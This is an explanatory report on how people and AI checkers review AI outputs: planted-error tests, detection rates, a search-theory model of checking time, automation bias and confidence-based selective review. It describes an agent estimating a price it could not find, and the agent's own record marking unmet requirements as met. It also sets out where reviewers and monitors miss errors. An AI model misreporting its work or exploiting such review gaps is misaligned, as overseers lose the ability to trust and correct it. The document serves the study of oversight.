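In one task in the first study, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

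The third study came closest to a planted-error test. Participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, and could search the web themselves. People using the standard display had about five minutes per answer and knew that their job was to judge it. But the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that this group caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers and also rejected two of 24 correct ones.

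### Why activity records can't replace the test

Planting errors tests reviewers more directly than the approvals, changes and time spent that most gates already record. An approval rate, for example, depends on how many outputs were good as well as on how well the reviewer judged them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 40 of them, along with ten good outputs. A careless reviewer rejects 50 outputs at random, probably including only two or three of the wrong ones. Both approve 95 percent of outputs, but the careful reviewer lets ten errors through and the careless one about 47.

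Designers use approval rates to decide how much freedom to give an agent. Jarmak cites a practitioner who suggests giving it more once people approve about 95 percent of its proposals unchanged. Jarmak notes that no measurement supports this cutoff.

An override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, shows how often the reviewer acted, but it also counts edits that leave errors in place. In the study by Biro and colleagues, each error was missed by at least 65 percent of physicians, while at most 45 percent sent the faulty draft without edits. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians made edits that would count as overrides but left the error in.

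Approvals can also hide corrections. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or target. The approval rate is 100 percent, though the agent might have got every query wrong. A log of what the reviewer changed is much more useful than a log of verdicts alone, but it still contains only the errors the reviewer noticed.

Time spent on review has a similar weakness. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants using the standard display spent an average of 271 seconds on the wrong answers they caught and 252 seconds on the ones they accepted, so a manager could hardly have told the two apart by time. Very short times are more informative, because someone who approves a 20-page report in 15 seconds has not read it. A longer time doesn't show that the review was any good.

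Asking reviewers how carefully they check is also a poor test of whether they catch errors. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to draft clinical documents. These users said they checked 70 percent of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Nobody observed the checking, and people may well overstate a habit their profession expects of them. Even if the figure is right, three outputs in ten were not checked line by line.

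### How many errors automated checkers catch

Litvak's finished test had 100 planted errors, ten in each of ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak ran these systems between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better. With 100 errors, the interval for the best system's detection rate runs from about 61 to 79 percent, and Litvak warns against ranking systems that scored close together. A model matched the systems' comments to the planted errors, and a person only spot-checked the matches, which adds some uncertainty.

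All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but different models missed different errors. A second automated check should therefore probably use a different model.

But combining systems also produces more comments to review. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 in all, before duplicates were removed. Some comments that matched no planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and others were probably false alarms. Litvak did not measure how many were false, so the 71 percent detection rate has no false-rejection rate to go with it, and a team can't tell how much reviewer time the extra catches would take.

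All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's advance registration and a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that gave the result they wanted. A careful reviewer would ask about this.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in model judges that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a good note and a copy containing one flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. They measured how often each of eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the good one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The designs did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered content, but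 in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with omissions. When a judge was given one note at a time, as it would be in practice, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

This gap is serious because omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in three published audits of AI-written clinical notes, according to Fox and colleagues. They suggest that a model asked whether anything is missing has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text. Rewording the question, taking votes among judges and optimising the prompt changed how readily the judges flagged problems, but didn't make them usefully better at telling good notes from bad.

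Detection of omissions improved when a model started from the transcript, listing its facts and then looking for each one in the note. When software ran each step separately, this method detected 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of good notes. A single prompt covering the whole procedure detected 36.9 percent, still missing nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of good notes.

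People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is a reason to have human reviewers look specifically for omissions, though they shouldn't be expected to find most of them. Only five of the 20 physicians reviewing messages to patients flagged the missed diabetic emergency. Reviewers could also use the method that helped the models and list what a document must contain before they open it.

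### Which review designs help

Explanations are the most common aid to reviewers and one of the riskiest. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026), in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice, but medical students were more likely to follow it. Experienced physicians could compare the explanation with what they knew. Reviewers without that knowledge can judge an explanation by little except how convincing it sounds, so explanations are least safe with reviewers who couldn't have done the work themselves.

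Jarmak suggests asking what an explanation lets a reviewer check that they couldn't check before. Suppose an agent changes how a program retries failed requests. A test that takes the program through a failure and a recovery shows the reviewer whether the retries stop, while a paragraph on why the new delay prevents overload gives them nothing to try. Research that Jarmak cites supports this distinction. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or mistakes mattered more, and that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking more worth the effort.

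Sources attached to help people check an answer can reassure them just by being there. In the second Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to highlighted screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39 percent of faulty answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the list. Each design came with different tasks, only two of which had faulty answers, so the differences could easily be due to the tasks.

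The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable, and others because they could see supporting evidence. Some had not opened all the screenshots. The other designs were bad at showing what the agent had failed to find, and the list did this better.

The third study compared the standard display with one that combined the list with links into the agent's record. Participants liked seeing the assumptions stated, because this told them about choices the agent had made for them. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 percent with the standard display to 77.1 percent with the combined one, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants rejected two fewer good answers with the combined display, and that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display.

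Participants caught errors faster with the new design, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. This may be partly because the design placed a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's record indicated was met, even when it wasn't. With 12 participants, these results are tentative, but they are a good reason to test whether a new review screen helps people detect errors, and not only whether it is faster or more popular. Any ticks should come from a separate check, not from the agent's account of its own work.

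Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer has better support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that force people to think before accepting AI advice, in a 199-person experiment that Jarmak describes. The designs reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, while explanations didn't reduce it. People liked the most effective designs least, so a team that chooses its review screen by satisfaction survey may well reject the most effective one. In the skin study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with an explanation.

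A 2026 trial seems to point the other way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant. They scored 75 percent with only conventional resources. But the AI scored nearly 90 percent by itself, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so following it usually helped. The result is therefore weak evidence about which order would help a reviewer catch the occasional bad output, which is the main purpose of a gate.

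Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answers could influence the AI's. When clinicians went first, the AI received their answers before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A designer who wants two independent opinions should therefore hide each one from the other party until the system has recorded both.

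At many gates, reviewers don't have time to work out an independent answer for every output. A quicker option is to ask them, at the moment of approval, for one specific piece of evidence, such as which passage in the source supports the dose in a clinical summary. To answer correctly, the reviewer has to find the passage, whereas ticking a box labelled "reviewed" takes a second. Jarmak recommends such questions for high-risk changes, but warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless. A tester can check whether the question makes a difference by planting errors before and after adding it.

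Warnings about particular outputs can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a score averaged from three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. If the models behind the traffic light miss an error, a green light could also make a reviewer less careful, as missing prompts seem to have done with the breast-screening readers. Anyone who adopts this design should include planted errors that the models rate green.

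## Setting review time per output as accuracy improves

A planted-error test measures how many errors a reviewer catches at their usual pace, but not whether that pace is right. Reviewers usually catch more errors when they spend longer on each output, but each extra minute tends to find fewer than the one before, and at some point preventing more errors isn't worth the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out where that point lies and how it moves as a model's drafts improve.

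### From searching the sea to checking a draft

Lijo borrows the mathematics from naval search theory. Bernard Koopman studied how to divide limited effort among the places where an enemy submarine or a downed pilot might be. He wrote up the US Navy's wartime studies in a confidential 1946 report and later published a reworked version of the theory (Koopman, 1957).

Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives Koopman's basic formula. Suppose an aircraft flies at random over an area *A* and detects anything within a strip of width *W*. In a short stretch of flight Δ*L*, it sweeps an area of *W*Δ*L*. If it hasn't found the target yet, its chance of doing so in that stretch is *W*Δ*L*/*A*. Combining the stretches over a flight of length *L* gives a detection probability of 1 − e^(−*WL*/*A*). Returns diminish because a random path keeps crossing water the aircraft has already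 searched. After sweeping a total area equal to *A*, the aircraft has a 63 percent chance of having found the target, whereas a perfectly systematic search would have found it for certain. Braga notes that navigation errors leave gaps and overlaps, so real searches fall between the two.

Lijo treats a reviewer reading a draft as the aircraft and an error as the target. A reviewer who looks steadily, with no better idea where the error is, has a roughly constant chance per minute of finding it if they haven't already. After *V* minutes, the detection rate is

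1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer catches 63 percent of errors in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen.

A designer can roughly estimate κ with a planted-error test. In the Magentic-UI study, people spent about five minutes on each answer and caught 13 of 24 wrong ones, which gives a κ of about 6.4 minutes. If the formula holds, they would have caught 79 percent in ten minutes. It would be wise to test that prediction before relying on the formula, by giving some reviewers twice as long as others.

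### The break-even error rate

The best checking time also depends on how often drafts are wrong and what an error costs. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs somebody later. The expected cost of an output, leaving aside the time spent requesting it, is the checking time, plus repairs to the errors caught, plus the damage from the errors missed:

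*V* + *q*(1 − e^(−*V*/κ))*R* + *q*e^(−*V*/κ)*c*.

Each error caught saves *c* − *R* minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes, and later ones save less. If the first minute saves less than the minute it takes, no amount of checking is worthwhile. This gives the break-even error rate:

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

Above that rate, the reviewer should continue until one more minute would save exactly one minute, which happens at

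*V** = κ ln(*q*/*q*†).

*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes the same kind of threshold in Koopman's work, where a region too unlikely to contain the target gets no search effort.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes up 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The table applies the formulas to drafts of different quality.

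| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | Total expected cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 | 3.0 min |

The break-even error rate depends on how the output is used, not on which model produced it. If the same output went into an internal note where an error would waste only an hour, the break-even rate would be 10 percent, and drafts with a 10 percent error rate wouldn't be worth checking. If an error wasted 100 hours, the break-even rate would be about 0.08 percent, and the same drafts would be worth 24 minutes of review each.

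Checking time varies with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate saves the same amount of time, as long as checking remains worthwhile. In the 100-hour case, going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy saves 11.5 minutes per output. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent saves the same amount, even though accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points instead of 9.

### Better drafts and easier checks

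Surprisingly, the number of escaped errors (the table's fourth column) doesn't change as the error rate of drafts falls from 30 percent to 1 percent. Better drafts contain fewer errors, but a sensible reviewer spends less time on each draft and so misses a larger share of them. In every case the reviewer stops when the chance that the draft contains an undetected error has fallen to 0.85 percent, because the expected benefit of another minute of review is then less than the value of that minute. Better drafts therefore save review time, but they reduce escaped errors only once the error rate drops below that threshold and the reviewer no longer checks them.

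Making errors easier to find can reduce both checking time and escaped errors. Suppose a new review screen puts each figure beside its source and halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate also halves. At a 10 percent error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, escaped errors fall from 8.5 to 4.2 per thousand, and total time falls from 18.3 to 11.4 minutes. Improving the drafts from 10 to 2 percent errors instead would reduce total time slightly more but leave escaped errors at 8.5 per thousand. Near the break-even rate, easier checking can make a longer check worthwhile. At a 1 percent error rate, the best checking time rises from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes.

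The one direct comparison with people, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), is only partly encouraging. Participants judged AI answers about a document, either with just the PDF or with a tool that showed supporting information. The tools made them faster, as the model predicts, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. They may have used the tools' whole benefit to work faster instead of judging more accurately.

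### The cost of misplaced trust

All these figures assume that the reviewer knows the error rate. A reviewer who believes drafts are better than they are will check too little. If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, *m* times as many errors escape, and the total cost per output rises by

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

If drafts have a 10 percent error rate but the reviewer thinks it is 1 percent, the reviewer checks each one for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses 85 errors per thousand drafts instead of 8.5. A manager timing the work would see a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the extra missed errors are counted.

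Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold wastes about seven minutes per output. Guessing high is therefore better when the error rate is uncertain.

Reviewers who estimate the error rate from their own catches will underestimate it, and each underestimate can shorten their reviews and lower the next estimate. Suppose 2 percent of drafts are wrong and the reviewer spends the recommended 4.3 minutes on each. They find errors in about 1.2 percent of drafts and miss the rest. If they take 1.2 percent as the true rate, the formula gives a review time of about 1.5 minutes. They then find errors in only 0.5 percent of drafts, conclude that the rate is below the threshold, and stop checking, even though 2 percent of drafts are still wrong. Planted errors prevent this by revealing the detection rate. Dividing the observed error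 rate by the detection rate gives the true error rate.

The true error rate can also rise. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate possible discoveries, filter them through an imperfect checker and learn from what passes. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid results become rarer, while the checker goes on accepting the same share of invalid ones. For example, if a batch contains 100 new valid results and 900 invalid ones, and the checker passes 90 percent of the valid results and 2 percent of the invalid ones, the reviewer receives 90 good results and 18 bad, an error rate of 17 percent. If a later batch contains only ten new valid results and again 900 invalid ones, the reviewer receives nine good and 18 bad, an error rate of 67 percent. With the costs in Lijo's example, the best checking time rises from about 15 to 22 minutes, although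 neither the generator nor the checker has got worse at anything it did before.

### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers checking AI drafts. Each draft was a brief that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and some drafts contained one planted wrong figure. The companies filed the accounts after the models' training data had been collected, so the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to look figures up. Each lookup showed one line of one company's accounts, and checking a whole draft took nine lookups. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as a loss of ten hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong.

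In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted, but not gradually. In 96 percent of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5 percent, it checked everything in just over half, and from 10 percent upwards, it always checked everything. Partial checks were still useful, since a single lookup caught 32 percent of planted errors and three caught 48 percent. The reviewer seems to have calculated whether a full check was worthwhile without considering the options in between.

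Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent but said the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and none for 29 of the 40. A wrong figure remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Under the stated time values, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

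The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked at a line that would have exposed the error, so errors escaped only when it looked at no such line. False reassurance therefore made the reviewer check less but did not make it worse at judging what it saw. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Leaving reassuring information about the drafter out of an automated checker's instructions is probably safer than including it with a caution.

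The experiment used one reviewer model, one kind of document and planted errors. It also couldn't test the most surprising prediction of Lijo's model, that escaped errors stay level as drafts improve. Lijo's formula describes a search that never quite reaches certainty, but this search could, since nine lookups found every error.

### What happens under other assumptions

The exact figures depend heavily on the shape of the detection curve. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, warned that Koopman's exponential curve suited many military searches but had "definite drawbacks" elsewhere, and solved the problem for curves of any shape. Lijo tried one curve in which errors become easier to find as the reviewer goes on and another in which they become harder. Under both, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors changed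 as drafts improved. Misplaced trust still made the work both faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it never made the work slower or better.

Lijo also assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, that repairs always work, that reviewers raise no false alarms, and that they read until their allotted time ends. If reviewers instead stop at the first error, escaped errors rise slightly as drafts become more accurate, from 6.0 per thousand outputs when 30 percent of drafts are wrong to 8.4 when 2 percent are.

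The curve fits worst for errors that the reviewer couldn't recognise however long they looked. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People dealt correctly with 82 percent of figures that contained a misspelt number and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent of those with errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Total time spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower people missed fewer errors once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. Using a single κ for all these errors would obscure that some reviewers need training rather than more time.

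### What is known about people

Nobody has tested Lijo's model on people. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, note that little research exists on how people check AI output in everyday use. Some experiments are relevant to parts of Lijo's model, but their results are mixed.

People sometimes check more when mistakes matter more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by paying participants more for correct answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), having money at stake also made people more likely to override AI advice. But in the study by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or seemed out of reach.

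There is less evidence that people adjust their effort to the actual error rate. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, and this did not change how people handled the next seven. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw only a model's answer checked wrong answers no more than right ones. With one way of displaying the model's uncertainty, participants reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones.

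People may also reduce their effort more than is optimal in Lijo's model. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés to assess. Some recruiters had help from a better AI and some from a worse one. Those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate. In Lijo's model, better drafts may not reduce errors, but they can't increase them as long as the reviewer knows the error rate. The recruiters may have trusted the better AI too much or had too little reason to care about the results.

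That second possibility matters at any gate where the reviewer doesn't bear the full consequences of escaped errors. Lijo calculates the review time that is best for everyone affected, including whoever deals with the error later. A reviewer who personally loses only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an error will act as if the break-even rate were 10 percent instead of 0.85 percent. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, using a similar detection curve. They show that a perfectly rational worker may delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view. A slight difference in how well someone checks can also move them from careful review to none.

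Having to correct errors can also discourage reviewers from flagging them. When participants in the Beck study had to supply the right figure for anything they marked as wrong, they marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. A gate that lets reviewers return a faulty draft with one click avoids this disincentive.

### Deciding what is wanted

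However quick checking becomes, a person still has to decide what the output should be. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a task into many small decisions, some of which the AI can't infer from the information it has. A person has to make those decisions even with a perfect checker, because knowing that a draft is wrong doesn't tell anyone what they wanted instead.

Liang simulates a task in which 30 percent of decisions are of this kind, and counts human effort in units of one such decision. With a weaker AI, people spend 0.84 units per decision in the task: 0.30 on specifying what they want and 0.54 on checking and correcting. With an AI that makes fewer mistakes and fixes most of them itself, checking and correcting fall to 0.06, but specifying stays at 0.30, so its share of the human work rises from about a third to more than four fifths. Liang chose these values for illustration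 rather than measuring them, but specifying takes up a larger share whenever checking takes less effort and the decisions stay the same.

People often can't make these decisions in advance. Liang gives the example of asking an AI to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction seems complete until the AI proposes something legally dubious or something the owner couldn't support, and the owner discovers a requirement they hadn't thought to state. Some of the time logged as review at an approval gate is spent working out such requirements. The experts who narrowed a kitchen safety rule from all liquids to flammable ones were partly checking the draft against its source and partly deciding what the robot should be allowed to do. Better automated checks would not have made that decision much faster.

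Users have less to specify when the AI learns their preferences, or when one general instruction settles many small choices. If the argument fails, Liang thinks the most likely reason is an AI that learns during a task. For now, a designer who expects review time to fall towards zero should measure how much of that time reviewers spend deciding.

### When checking means redoing the work

A more basic objection is that a proper check takes as long as doing the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about policing. An older, purpose-built system might produce a risk score, which an officer could weigh against what they knew of the case, but a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently, so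 the model is either unnecessary or saves no time. They conclude that a police force can't have both the time savings and real human oversight.

This argument is right about some outputs. If finding an error takes as long, on average, as doing the task, Lijo's formula implies that catching 90 percent of errors takes 2.3 times as long as the task, so the officer would do better to ignore the draft and start afresh. Checking a summary of a witness statement may come close to this. To find out whether the summary has left out something important, the officer has to read the statement and decide what matters in it, which is most of the work of summarising. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that when checking takes about as much effort as the task, people will often skip the check and accept the answer.

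But recognising an error is often much easier than producing the right answer. A programmer may spend a day finding the cause of a crash, while a colleague can run the corrected program in a minute. A mathematician may need months to find a proof that a proof checker can verify in moments. Experts took about three and a half minutes to compare each kitchen safety rule with its source sentences, without having to search 40 documents for them. In each case, a narrow question, such as whether the program still crashes, has been separated from the work of finding the answer.

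Checking only whether an output passes its tests may miss what matters. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that had passed its tests was often still unfit for use. A reviewer then has to judge the code's design and whether it fits the rest of the system, which takes longer than running tests.

Much professional work lies between these extremes. Lijo reanalyses measurements from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on realistic work tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, or 27 percent as long. If an expert reviewed every draft, even perfect, instant drafts would make the work at most 3.7 times faster. GPT-5's drafts made it between 1.1 and 3.6 times faster, depending on how much work it took to fix the bad ones. These figures show that review doesn't always mean redoing the work, but they assume that the reviewer misses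 nothing.

Review can also cost more than the work when machines do both. In another of Lijo's tests, a smaller model drafted 20 financial briefs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Sonnet checked every line and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors.

A designer can decide whether machine drafts are worth using for a particular output by comparing the total time spent on drafting and review with the time needed to do the work by hand. In the earlier example, drafts with a 10 percent error rate took 18.3 minutes each, counting checking, repairs and escaped errors. If a person could write the item in 15 minutes and rarely made mistakes, the drafts wouldn't be worth using. If writing it took an hour, the drafts would save most of that time, even with a careful review.

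## Deciding which outputs may pass without human review

Some outputs in a queue are usually more likely to be wrong than others. A team that gives them all the same review spends too much time on the safe ones and too little on the risky ones. Selective review lets low-risk outputs through automatically and sends the rest to people. A person approves the rule for skipping review rather than each output that skips it, and the team has to test that rule before relying on it.

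### Setting the cut-off

1. Give each output a risk score. This could be the model's stated confidence, an automated checker's verdict, or a prediction based on past errors.
2. Set a reliability target, the share of correct results that the human and machine together must reach.
3. Take a random sample of outputs with known right answers and try every possible cut-off on it. Choose the one that needs the least human review while still meeting the target.
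4. Freeze that cut-off and test it on a second random sample. The first sample can't confirm it, because the winning cut-off may have looked good partly by luck.
5. In use, send every output on the risky side of the cut-off to a person.

If a share *c* of outputs skips review, a share *a* of those is correct, and a share *h* of the reviewed outputs ends up correct, the overall reliability is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*. *a* depends on both the system's average accuracy and how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones.

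For example, suppose two systems each get 800 of 1,000 outputs right. Each system's 600 most confident outputs skip review, and reviewers deliver a correct result for 90 percent of the outputs they review. If the first system's confidence is a good guide to correctness, 570 of its 600 unreviewed outputs might be correct. Reviewers add 360 correct results from the other 400, for a total of 930. If the second system's confidence is unrelated to correctness, only 480 of its 600 are correct, and the total is 840. Reviewing all of the second system's outputs would raise its total only to 900.

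### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to 16 AI agents that audit medical records. Each agent answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each agent and the other half to test it.

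On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. But to meet a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' confidence scores, which they evaluated using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.681 and GPT-5.4 had 0.601. Across all 16 agents, AUROC was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to which agent needs less review.

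Chatrath and colleagues searched for cut-offs that reached 81 percent reliability on the first half, five points above the 76 percent target, to allow for luck. A cut-off then qualified only if the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its reliability in the second half met the target. With Sonnet 5, 264 of those 375 cases skipped review, and the model was right on about 84 percent of them. Allowing for chance, the true share could be as low as 80 percent. Adding the reviewed cases gives an overall lower bound of 82.6 percent, so the cut-off qualified. The GLM-5.2 cut-off sent only 10.9 percent of cases to people and reached 76.2 percent reliability, but it did not qualify because its lower bound was 72.5 percent. Across a range of targets, 95 percent of cut-offs qualified with the five-point margin and only 46 percent without it.

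The review percentages for a single target are a rough guide, because an agent that uses few confidence values has few possible cut-offs. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC but needed human review of 61.9 percent of cases, because its nearest usable cut-off gave 87.4 percent reliability, far above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

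A bigger weakness is that nobody measured the reviewers' accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90 percent of cases right, so no cut-off could exceed 90 percent reliability. GPT-5.4's cut-off still meets the target if reviewers get 80.5 percent right, and Sonnet 5's if they get 67.7 percent right. Reviewers could do worse than their usual average, because the cases that reach them are likely to be harder. A planted-error test should therefore use outputs that the cut-off would send to review. The target is also low for medical work, and when it was raised to 85 percent, every agent needed human review of more than 90 percent of cases.

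### Labelling with an error guarantee

READY's result concerns future cases of the same kind. A team with a fixed collection to process can get a guarantee about that collection by using the algorithm in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025). The user chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong labels and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

Suppose an AI has labelled 10,000 articles and given each label an uncertainty score. The user wants at most 5 percent of the final labels to be wrong, with 95 percent confidence. Experts first label a random sample of 500 articles. For each cut-off, the user counts the sampled articles that the AI got wrong and that would have skipped review. The user then calculates an upper bound on the share of such articles in the whole collection. With invented numbers, the results might be:

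| Highest uncertainty that skips review | Articles that skip review | Wrong labels among them in the sample of 500 | Estimated share of all labels | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 5,500 | 14 | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 7,500 | 24 | 4.8% | 6.7% |

The estimate for the last cut-off is below the 5 percent limit, but the true figure could be as high as 6.7 percent, so the algorithm uses the previous cut-off. The AI's labels stand for 5,500 articles, and experts label the other 4,500. Including the sampled articles that would otherwise have skipped review, experts read about 4,775 articles instead of 10,000.

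Loosening the cut-off can only add errors, so trying many cut-offs doesn't raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck, as it usually would. The algorithm moves from strict cut-offs to loose ones and stops as soon as an upper bound on the error share exceeds 5 percent. It can go too far only if the bound is too low at the first cut-off where the true error share exceeds 5 percent. A valid 95 percent bound is too low there at most one time in twenty.

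The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The collection is fixed. The guarantee doesn't cover articles that arrive later.
- The sample is random. If experts label whichever articles are easiest to obtain, the bound may be wrong.
- The upper bound is valid. A common shortcut based on the normal distribution is only approximate, especially with few errors in the sample.
- The experts are right. If they mislabel 3 percent of the 4,500 articles, they add 135 errors, which could push the total above 5 percent.

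Even when all of these hold, the limit applies to the collection as a whole. In the example, up to 430 labels could be wrong, all of them among the 5,500 that skipped review, which is nearly 8 percent of the unreviewed labels. Someone who will use the unreviewed labels separately needs a stricter limit. So does someone who cares about a particular group of articles, because the errors may all fall in that group.

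The guarantee holds even when the uncertainty scores are poor, but poor scores leave experts with more items to label. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident about one group of items and always right but unsure about another. Experts would then label the whole second group even though the model had already labeled it correctly. Correcting the scores separately for each group helps. When they did this for news articles grouped by the politics of their source, the share of articles that experts didn't have to label rose from 13.7 to 16.7 percent.

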